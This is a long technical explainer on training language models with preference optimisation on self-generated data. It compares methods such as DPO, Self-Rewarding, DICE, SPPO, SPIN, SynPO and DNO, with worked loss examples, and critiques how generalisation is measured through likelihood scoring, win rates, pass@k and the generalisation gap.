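# Do language models generalise better after preference optimisation on self-generated data? Claims, mechanisms and measurement

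## What is preference optimisation on self-generated data?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or a program marks one answer to a prompt as better than another, and training makes the better answer more probable. Originally, people compared the answers. More recently, several research groups have had the model being trained write the answers, and have used a second program or that same model to compare them.

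Self-generated data is attractive because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can answer prompts continuously. But these methods usually come with a larger claim, that a model can train on its own ranked answers and improve at tasks outside the training. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, credit their method with "strong generalist abilities across different tasks". Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, likewise report better general performance after training on synthetic preferences.

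If a model writes all of its own training data, no new facts enter, so it is unclear why training on that data would improve it. The model may already be able to produce good answers, but unreliably, and ranking its answers lets training make the good ones more likely. Or information may have come from outside the model, through the labels, the starting data or a stronger model's answers. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing in some detail how the training loop works and where its data and labels come from.

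Self-generated data are training examples whose answers, and sometimes prompts and labels, come from the model being trained. Automated optimisation is a training loop in which no person writes answers or labels preferences while it runs. A closed loop is a stricter version in which every answer, label and piece of feedback comes from the model itself.

### One round of the loop

In each round, the model answers every prompt in a batch several times, sampling each token from its own probabilities so that the answers vary. A scoring rule grades the answers. A selection step then uses the grades to form preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Training adjusts the model to favour the preferred answers more than before, and the adjusted model answers the next batch.

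Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran this loop on Llama 2 70B, an openly released Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt, graded them, and was trained on 3,964 preference pairs. The new model repeated the process, producing 6,942 pairs to train the next one. The experiment stopped after these two rounds of preference training. Most loops in this literature are about as short, and most use smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

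The loops keep sampling because a fixed collection of comparisons becomes outdated. It describes answers from an earlier model, and the current model gives different ones as training proceeds. Researchers call answers on-policy when they come from the current version of the model. In practice the loops only approximate this, because the model writes all of a round's answers at the start. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that the sample matches the model less closely as the update goes on.

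### Turning a preference into a loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss for preference optimisation comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method in which people compare answers, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that this network scores highly.

The separate network is a reward model. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Its usual foundation is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952, which gives every answer a hidden quality score and lets the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

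$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. An answer with score 2 beats an answer with score 1 about 73% of the time, and an answer with score 12 beats one with score 11 equally often, because only the difference between the scores matters. To fit a reward model, researchers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over many pairs with known winners, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

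The model also rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that human preferences are sometimes circular. This is one motive for the methods described as "Nash" or "self-play", which work with the probability that one answer beats another and do not require a single scale of quality.

A language model that trained purely to raise its score would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to like. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

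$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under $p$ to its probability under $q$, and averages this over answers drawn from $p$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reference model $q$ gives them 50% each while the trained model $p$ gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is then $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$.

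Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the model under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that this problem has an exact solution:

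$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal trained model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. If one answer has a reward higher than another's by exactly $\beta$, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. An answer to which the reference model gave no probability stays at zero however good it is. (Real language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so the limit that matters in practice is which answers turn up in a handful of samples.)

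The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by turning the equation round:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model under training in place of the ideal one, the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the language model itself. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

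$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over all pairs. The quantity $h(y)$ is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less so. RLHF uses the preferences to train a reward model and then uses the reward model to train the language model; DPO, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the contrast, trains the language model on the preferences directly. The penalty for drifting has not gone away. It enters through the reference model in the denominator of $h$, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

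### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives each answer in a single pair a probability of 0.010, and $\beta = 0.1$, the value that both Yuan and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues used. Real answers run to hundreds of words and have vastly smaller probabilities, but only the ratios between probabilities matter.

Before training, the model equals the reference. Both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some updates, the probability of the preferred answer has risen to 0.020 and that of the rejected answer has fallen to 0.005. The logarithms are now $\log 2 = 0.693$ and $\log 0.5 = -0.693$. Their difference is 1.386, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.139. Since $\sigma(0.139) = 0.535$, the loss is now $-\log 0.535 = 0.626$.

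That is a small reduction in loss for a fourfold change in the odds, because $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 1$, the same probabilities would give $\sigma(1.386) = 0.8$ and a loss of 0.223. To reach 0.8 with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one would have to rise by a factor of about a million. With a low $\beta$, training therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart for longer, and the model can move further from the reference model.

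Now suppose that both answers become less probable, the preferred one falling to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.00125. The odds between them have again changed fourfold, so the DPO loss is the same as before, 0.626. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which were not compared. Wu and colleagues' main criticism of losses on pairs is that they guarantee a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, but not that the preferred answer becomes more probable.

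DPO also ignores the size of the gap between two answers' grades. It treats a pair graded 5 and 1 exactly as it treats a pair graded 5 and 4. Tsai and colleagues add that when a round starts with the current model as its own reference, every pair has the same weight in the first update. Later updates give more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly, but this weight depends on the model's probabilities and not on the judge's grades.

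When repeating the loop, some methods use the model from the previous round as the new reference, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not its total distance from the starting model. Under the exact solution above, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the exponents add up. With an unchanging reward and perfect optimisation, three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would therefore produce the same model as one round with a weaker penalty of $\beta \approx 0.033$.

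Online reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own samples but, unlike DPO, does not need them in pairs. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in RLHF, the model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. The training program subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference, then raises or lowers the probability of that answer before the model writes new ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it does not need the additional network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. Someone has to supply the reward in these algorithms as well.

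### Who decides the winner

The DPO loss takes the preference labels as given, so swapping them would train the model towards the worse answers. All the information about answer quality comes from the rule that builds the pairs, and the published methods differ mainly in that rule.

In the self-rewarding loop, the model is its own judge, which means a language model instructed to score or compare answers. Yuan and colleagues instruct the model to score each answer out of five, adding one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the scores vary between attempts, the model scores each of its four answers three times and the program takes the average. The answer with the highest average becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. If the two averages are equal, the program drops the prompt.

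They argue that a separate reward model becomes the bottleneck because it stays frozen while the language model improves. A judge that shares its weights with the writer can improve along with it. But if the model has learned something false, it may write the falsehood and then give it the top score, and training will make it more probable. The process also relies partly on outside input. Human judgement shaped the judge, because the grading examples included only evaluations whose order agreed with human rankings. A different, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts in the main experiments. Every 200 steps, Claude 2, a model from another company, compared the latest answers with earlier ones to decide when training should stop.

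*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DICE, a method that scores answers without grading instructions. It uses the equation that expresses a reward as a ratio of probabilities. Any model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is high for answers that DPO made more probable than they were before. DICE samples 16 answers to each prompt, computes this reward for each, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

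Without correction, the rule strongly favoured longer responses. In the first round, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a small penalty per character, set so that the average difference is near zero. They also mix in pairs from the original DPO training, because they consider the implicit reward an imperfect proxy for human preferences and worry that training will merely reinforce the model's existing preferences.

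The DICE paper describes the method as free of external feedback. This is accurate for the new labels, but the implicit reward came from DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had graded answers from a pool of other models. DICE therefore extends GPT-4's past judgements to answers GPT-4 never saw. The experimenters also chose between two values of $\beta$ using scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer.

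Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), developed by Wu and colleagues, uses a small outside model, PairRM, as the judge. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, against 7 or 8 billion in the models it judges, and was trained on human preference data. The model being trained samples five answers to each prompt, PairRM compares them in pairs, and the answers with the highest and lowest average scores go into the training set.

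SPPO then replaces the DPO loss with a squared error. For an answer $y$ that beats a fraction $\hat{P}$ of the current model's samples, it minimises

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat{P} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round and $\eta$ a constant. An answer that wins half its comparisons stays where it is, one that wins more becomes more probable, and one that wins less becomes less so. Since each answer has its own target, the trick of letting both sink no longer satisfies the loss.

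Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) builds preference pairs without a judge. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes prompts for which a supervised dataset already contains a good answer, and always treats that answer as preferred to the model's own. After each round, the updated model writes new rejected answers, which are harder to tell from the dataset's.

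Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. After that, there is no difference left to learn from, so SPIN can bring a model up to its targets but not past them. If the model writes something better than the target, SPIN still labels it the loser. Tsai and colleagues raise this objection against the variant they tested.

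SynPO, the method of Dong and colleagues, creates preferred answers by rewriting the model's own. They train a copy of the initial model as a refiner, using 18,000 answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The refiner receives a prompt and the current model's answer, and learns to turn that answer into GPT-4 Turbo's. In each round, it rewrites the current model's answers to 50,000 prompts that the system has generated itself. The rewritten answer becomes the preferred one, and an answer from the initial model becomes the rejected one. Self-generated preference optimisation (SGPO) similarly pairs a refined answer with the original and treats the refined one as preferred.

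A scoring model filters the SynPO pairs and keeps those with a clear gap in score. For the Mistral 7B runs, the scorer is again PairRM. For the Llama 3 8B runs, Dong and colleagues describe it as "Llama3 itself", but the model they name is ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, a reward model built on Llama 3. Chen and colleagues report in the DICE paper that this model was trained on a million preference examples. The word "self" in a method's name therefore needs checking against the models used in the experiment. SynPO updates the model with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares average log-probabilities per token and needs no reference model.

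Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) relies most heavily on a teacher, a stronger model that guides the one in training (the student). Rosset and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Tsai and colleagues later reimplemented its practical version from the published description. In their main runs, the student writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o adds a sixth and grades all six side by side on a scale from 0 to 6. Each answer that scores at least 5 is paired, as the preferred answer, with every answer that scores at least two points lower. A student answer needs to lead the teacher's by only one point, to offset the teacher's bias towards its own writing. Each round also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds.

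The "Nash" in the name refers to the goal, a model that no rival beats more than half the time. Proofs show that idealised versions of DNO and SPPO approach such a model. These proofs concern only winning under one preference function, averaged over one distribution of prompts, so they do not guarantee general improvement. Tsai and colleagues say that the theorem for DNO does not guarantee rising benchmark scores, and that it does not apply to the practical procedure, which uses finite samples and rough grades.

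### From closed loop to teacher

The table arranges the methods roughly by how much help arrives from outside, with the least at the top.

| Method | Where the preferred answer comes from | What picks the winner | Main outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | the model | the model's own written grades | human seed answers and rankings |
| DICE | the model, plus some replayed pairs | the model's own probabilities | GPT-4 grades from an earlier DPO run |
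| SPPO | the model | PairRM, a small preference model | human comparisons behind PairRM |
| SPIN | a supervised dataset | a fixed rule | the dataset's answers |
| SynPO | a refiner made from the initial model | a fixed rule and a filter | 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers |
| DNO | the model or the teacher | the teacher's grades | a teacher that writes and grades throughout |

None of these methods is strictly a closed loop, and the middle of the ranking is debatable. DICE ranks above SPPO because SPPO consults an outside model in every round and DICE does not. But the outside model behind DICE's labels was GPT-4, so someone concerned mainly with the influence of stronger models could reasonably swap the two. SynPO, unlike most of the others, makes its own prompts, but it ranks low because of the source of its refiner's training. The SPIN paper refers to human answers, but the targets in its experiments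 come from UltraChat, a set of synthetic dialogues from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The position on this scale matters because of distillation, which is training a weaker model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger one. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model is trained using DNO with GPT-4o as teacher and then does better on a wide range of tasks. It may have learned to use its existing knowledge better. But it was also trained on GPT-4o's answers and GPT-4o's judgements of tens of thousands of pairs. Copying a broadly capable teacher would probably produce broad improvement too, so that improvement alone is poor evidence that self-generated data caused it.

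A student model can copy both a teacher's answers and its preferences between answers. In the runs of Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o's own answer was the winner in about 51% of first-round training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 67% for Mistral 7B. By the third round these shares had fallen to 28% and 23%, so the students learned less from GPT-4o's text and more from their own better answers. But GPT-4o still chose every winner, so the students could still learn its preferences. Tsai and colleagues suggest "preference distillation" as an interpretation of the runs in which a larger model of the same family did the grading.

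The source of the improvement doesn't matter to someone who only wants a better small model. It does matter for the claim that a model improves by training on its own ranked answers. Testing that claim requires a comparison run that uses the same teacher without the loop, such as fine-tuning the student directly on the teacher's answers with the same amount of training. Tsai and colleagues did not run that control, and they cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which plain fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did better than the AI-feedback pipelines under study. For DICE, the corresponding comparison is to train the same DPO-tuned model further on the old GPT-4-labelled pairs alone. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison, so their experiment is a cleaner test of what the new samples add, even though the labels trace back to GPT-4.

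## What does generalisation mean here, and how is it scored?

A control run can show that a training loop caused an improvement, but not what kind of improvement it was, which depends on how the test questions differ from the training prompts. Papers on preference optimisation use "generalisation" for at least five kinds of test, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, uses a broader classification with six types, including compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The five types below are based on the tests that researchers run after preference training.

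### Five senses of the word

The easiest test uses new prompts of the same kind as those in training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Scoring such a model on other Reddit posts shows whether it learned more than the training examples, but a model that has only learned patterns specific to Reddit summaries will also pass.

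Karouzos and colleagues also ran their models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a new domain for the same summarisation task. The source text is formal and the expected summary looks different. In their other experiments, the domain changed from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

One kind of generalisation is solving harder instances of the same problem, such as arithmetic word problems with eight steps after training on problems with two or three. A single score on a test of mixed difficulty cannot detect this, because the whole rise may come from easy problems that the model could already solve but sometimes got wrong. The experimenter has to report the score separately for each level of difficulty.

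A more ambitious claim is that gains carry over to new tasks with a different answer format, as when a model trained on preferences between chat answers then does better on multiple-choice exams. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models with strong mathematics scores on other tasks, including conversational question answering and following instructions. The gains in mathematics carried over for some models but not for others.

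Retention, the most modest of the five, means that a model keeps skills that training did not target. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models on preferences between chat answers, then checked whether the models' accuracy fell on ten multiple-choice tasks.

The same test can be used to measure retention or transfer to a new task, and an unchanged score counts as success for the first but failure for the second. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports scores on six standard tasks to show that its method causes no consistent decline, while Dong and colleagues report higher scores on the same six as evidence of better general performance. Win rates on public chat benchmarks measure something between generalisation to new prompts and generalisation to a new domain, because the questions come from a different collection than the training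 prompts but are still chat requests. These win rates cannot detect transfer to a different answer format.

### How the scores are computed

Most multiple-choice scores in this literature come from answer likelihood. The model writes nothing. The evaluation program feeds it the question followed by each option in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens:

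$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log p(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program, calculates this score. Every extra token lowers the total, so raw likelihood favours short options. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.2, and another has four tokens with probability 0.6 each. The short option wins on the total, by −1.61 to −2.04, but the long option wins on the average per token, by −0.51 to −1.61. The harness therefore also offers a version that divides the total by the option's length in bytes. Another correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, so that common phrases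 gain no advantage.

The prompt format matters at least as much. The program can score the text of each option, or list the options with letters and score only the letters. On the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that listing the options raised the accuracy of Mixtral 8x7B from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered that of Falcon 7B from 40.2% to 25.9%. Preference training rarely changes a score that much, so a before-and-after comparison is meaningful only if both runs use the same format.

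Exact match applies to answers that the model writes itself. The evaluation program extracts the final answer from the model's working, usually with a text pattern, and compares it with the reference. It can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer is in an unexpected form, so training a model to end its answers in the expected way can raise the score without improving its arithmetic.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed comparison answer, so its meaning depends on which comparison is used. Karouzos and colleagues compare each output with a human-written reference. Najafi and Fyshe use the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2 and compare each trained model with the same model before preference training, so 50% means no change. They warn that their win rates are not comparable across model sizes, because each size is compared with a different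 model. They report length-controlled win rates, which use regression to adjust for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

A judge can rate each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's answer, and the model's score is the average over all prompts. Researchers can use this score to track one model over time, as long as the judge and its instructions stay the same. The scale is coarse, though, and a model that already averages 9 has little room to improve its score.

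For problems with checkable answers, pass@k is the share for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Evaluators usually draw a larger number $n$ of samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. With 3 correct answers among 10 samples, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%.

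Pass@k is useful here because it helps to separate how reliably a model solves problems from how many it can solve at all. Imagine a model that solves each problem in a set 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is 97%. After training, it solves half of the problems every time and the other half never. Pass@1 has risen to 50%, and pass@10 has fallen to 50%. Someone who looked only at pass@1 would report a large gain, although the model can now solve fewer problems. Pass@k needs tasks on which guessing rarely works, since ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time.

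Diversity can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues sample 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and compare the outputs within each prompt. Their syntactic measure counts distinct word sequences of up to five words, corrected for length. Their semantic measure converts each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and subtracts the average similarity between vectors from 1. Their logical measure uses a separate model to estimate how often sentences from different outputs imply or contradict each other, and is above 1 when contradictions are more common. More diversity is not always better, since sixteen summaries of one article should vary in wording but not disagree about what happened.

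### The usual task panels

Two panels of tasks matter most below. The first is the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face. *SimPO* (2024) used them to measure side effects of preference training, and *LSC-DPO* still did so in October 2026. The second is Najafi and Fyshe's panel of ten tasks, which uses prompts without solved examples.

| Task | What the model has to do | Panel |
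|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | answer difficult school science questions | both |
| HellaSwag | pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | both |
| MMLU | answer exam questions in 57 subjects | both |
| Winogrande | decide which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence | both |
| TruthfulQA | prefer true answers to popular misconceptions | six-task |
| GSM8K | write out solutions to school arithmetic problems | six-task |
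| ARC-Easy | answer easier school science questions | ten-task |
| PIQA | pick the workable way to do a physical job | ten-task |
| OpenBookQA | apply basic science facts to new situations | ten-task |
| MathQA | choose the answer to a mathematical word problem | ten-task |
| RACE | answer questions about a passage from an English exam | ten-task |
| CommonsenseQA | answer questions about everyday knowledge | ten-task |

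Of the twelve benchmarks, only GSM8K normally requires the model to write an answer. The other eleven are multiple choice and are usually scored by the likelihood the model assigns to each option.

A model can score well above zero on such tasks by guessing. In the ten-task panel, two tasks have two options, six have four and two have five, so guessing would average about 29%. Najafi and Fyshe's smallest model, with 135 million parameters, peaks at 34.4%, so it has very little skill to retain or lose. For their model with 360 million parameters, they compare DPO with their own method, MMPO, at the settings where each has its highest win rate. DPO's average accuracy is 35.0% and MMPO's is 36.5%. The difference of 1.5 points is about a fifth of MMPO's margin over guessing.

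An average can also stay level or rise while scores improve on some tasks and fall on others. In *SimPO*, preference training generally raised scores on ARC and HellaSwag and slightly lowered them on MMLU, a test of knowledge. *FocalPO* (2025) reports a higher six-task average after DPO, but lower scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic. In *Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion* (2024), every preference method lowered scores on MMLU and GSM8K and raised them on HellaSwag and Winogrande.

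A large change on one task can also dominate the average. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a six-task average of 58.4 for a Llama 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and 62.6 after SimPO. TruthfulQA rose by 14.2 points and MMLU fell by 0.7. TruthfulQA accounts for 55% of the total gain, and the other five tasks improved by an average of 2.3 points. Dong and colleagues' self-generated data produced a similar pattern, with average gains of 3.19% and 5.00% on two models and a gain of over 16% on TruthfulQA. If these are percentage points, a 16-point rise on one task adds 2.7 points to a six-task average, more than half of either average gain.

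TruthfulQA scores may change so much partly because of how they are calculated. The usual leaderboard version reports the share of probability that the model assigns to true answers, so even small shifts in probability change the score. Scores on the other multiple-choice tasks change only when a different option ranks first.

### What likelihood scoring can miss

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes how multiple-choice accuracy in models still in training improves only when the correct option becomes the most probable one. If the correct option's probability rises from 20% to 45% while a wrong option stays at 50%, accuracy does not change. A model can therefore become much more likely to write correct answers before its multiple-choice score rises.

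Likelihood scoring also leaves out what preference training changes most directly, the text the model writes. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out that the method restricts the model to the given options and prevents it from reasoning in writing before it answers. The score therefore doesn't reflect any benefit from learning to check its working, and it can stay the same even if the model has begun to ramble, refuse harmless requests or repeat itself.

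The two kinds of scoring can give very different results. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored several chat models on MMLU, first by the probability of the first token and then by the answer in the text they wrote. Gemma 7B Instruct scored 30.2% by the first method and 50.8% by the second. A Mistral 7B model scored 53.2% and 53.6%, so the size of the error depends on the model. The choice of scoring can also change how models rank. In *daVinci-LLM* (2026), OLMo 2 7B slightly outperforms Qwen 2.5 3B under likelihood scoring, but Qwen does better when both have to produce an answer.

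In an extreme case, the score may be based on answers that the model would almost never give. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, allowing only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 trials with Qwen3 4B, the most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the question itself. The five numbers had a median combined probability of around $10^{-15}$. The scoring program still produced a forecast by rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right. Their prompt contained two competing instructions, which ordinary benchmark prompts do not, so failures this severe are probably rare on MMLU. A simple precaution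 is to report how much probability the permitted answers receive before rescaling.

Likelihood scores can still be useful. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 models on ten datasets. When each option was turned into a separate statement and the most probable statement was taken as the model's answer, scores rose only slowly with model size, and instruction tuning made little difference. Answers to direct prompts improved sharply with both. But ordinary likelihood scoring, with the question and its options in the prompt, followed much the same pattern as direct prompting in a check of 51 models. This supports using MMLU scores to track broad changes in ability between models, but it is weaker support for using them to detect what one round of preference training did to a single model's writing.

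### The generalisation gap and its flaw

To measure generalisation across domains, Karouzos and colleagues report the generalisation gap, which is the score on the source domain (where the preference data came from) minus the score on the target domain. A small gap is supposed to mean that training carried over well to the target domain.

The gap between Reddit and news scores was present before any preference training. Llama 3.1 8B beat the human reference on 44.97% of Reddit posts and 15.96% of news articles, a gap of 29.0 points. OLMo 3 7B beat it on 41.78% and 39.14%, a gap of 2.6 points. Neither model had yet learned from the Reddit preferences, so these gaps cannot measure how well that learning transferred. They reflect what each model could already do and the references it was compared with, since a Reddit user's summary may be easier or harder to beat than a newspaper's highlights.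 On the cooking and engineering questions, Llama's gap before training was negative, at −6.8 points.

The gap also shrinks when the source score falls, so a model damaged by training can appear to generalise well. Karouzos and colleagues attribute one of their negative gaps partly to this kind of forgetting.

A better measure starts from the change on the target domain, $\Delta_T$, which is the target score after preference training minus the target score just before it. Dividing by the corresponding change on the source domain gives a transfer ratio, $\Delta_T / \Delta_S$. Three invented models show how these measures differ from the gap:

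| Model | Source score | Target score | Final gap | Change on target | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 → 70 | 20 → 38 | 32 | +18 | 0.9 |
| B | 50 → 70 | 48 → 50 | 20 | +2 | 0.1 |
| C | 50 → 40 | 48 → 45 | −5 | −3 | 0.3 |

A carried nine tenths of its improvement into the new domain, B carried over almost none, and C got worse in both domains, yet the gap ranks C best and A worst. C's ratio is positive only because both of its changes are negative, so the ratio can be interpreted only alongside the changes themselves. The ratio also becomes unstable when the source score barely moves, since a half-point change in the denominator can come from chance. A also had more room to improve than B, which is a reason to report the starting scores as well.

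The "before" score should come from the model immediately before preference training, because supervised fine-tuning often comes first and can change the target score by itself. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* is a precedent for measuring change this way. Its Transferability Index relates performance in other domains to performance in mathematics, with positive values for successful transfer and negative ones for a decline.

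### What theory means by the word

In mathematical work, generalisation has a narrower meaning. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a family of losses that includes DPO. They call a new preference pair an error if training has failed to raise the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With $h(y)$ as in the DPO loss, the population risk is the probability of an error on a new pair from the same distribution as the training pairs:

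$$\mathcal{R} = P\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] \le 0\big)$$

Their question is how this risk grows when some training labels are wrong. In the main version, each label flips independently with probability $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, and that the two clusters call for opposite choices between the same two one-token answers. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability

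$$\mathcal{R} \le c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad \text{for} \quad \epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs, $d$ the number of dimensions in the representation, $\gamma$ a measure of how tight the clusters are, and $c$ a constant. For tight clusters and plenty of data, the risk stays close to zero even when a large minority of labels are wrong. Otherwise, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2)$, leaving aside logarithmic factors. Going from 10% to 40% wrong labels multiplies this quantity by 16. At 50% the labels carry no information, and the expected risk is one half.

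Im and Li checked the pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about particular behaviours, using 90% of each dataset for training and 10% for testing. Accuracy withstood more noise on the behaviour whose two classes were further apart in the model's representations. Because the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the experiment, like the theorem, concerns new prompts of the same kind and doesn't support claims about new tasks.

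Ranking a pair correctly, in this sense, also doesn't mean that the model will write the better answer. If the reference model finds the rejected answer 100 times as probable as the preferred one, and training reduces that factor to 50, the pair counts as correct even though the model is still 50 times as likely to write the rejected answer. Najafi and Fyshe chose settings by the share of validation pairs that the model ranked correctly, and this measure always favoured the smallest $\beta$, 0.01. But with that value, DPO training reduced Llama 3.2 1B's win rate from 44.7% to 11.8% over five epochs.

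The theorem fits self-generated data less well than human data because it assumes that labels are flipped independently. That is a reasonable model of careless annotators, but when a model judges its own answers, its errors are less likely to be independent, and more pairs from the same judge would only repeat them. The analysis also covers a fixed set of pairs, and Im and Li leave the extension to online training open.

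## What do the published gains across language tasks show?

Theorems of this kind do not cover new tasks, so the claim that self-training improves a model broadly rests on experiments. The best-known experiments, from 2024, used models that are now outdated, so their absolute scores are mostly of historical interest. The changes in score between training rounds still matter, because the claims of broad improvement depend on them.

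### Self-Rewarding: higher win rates, lower task scores

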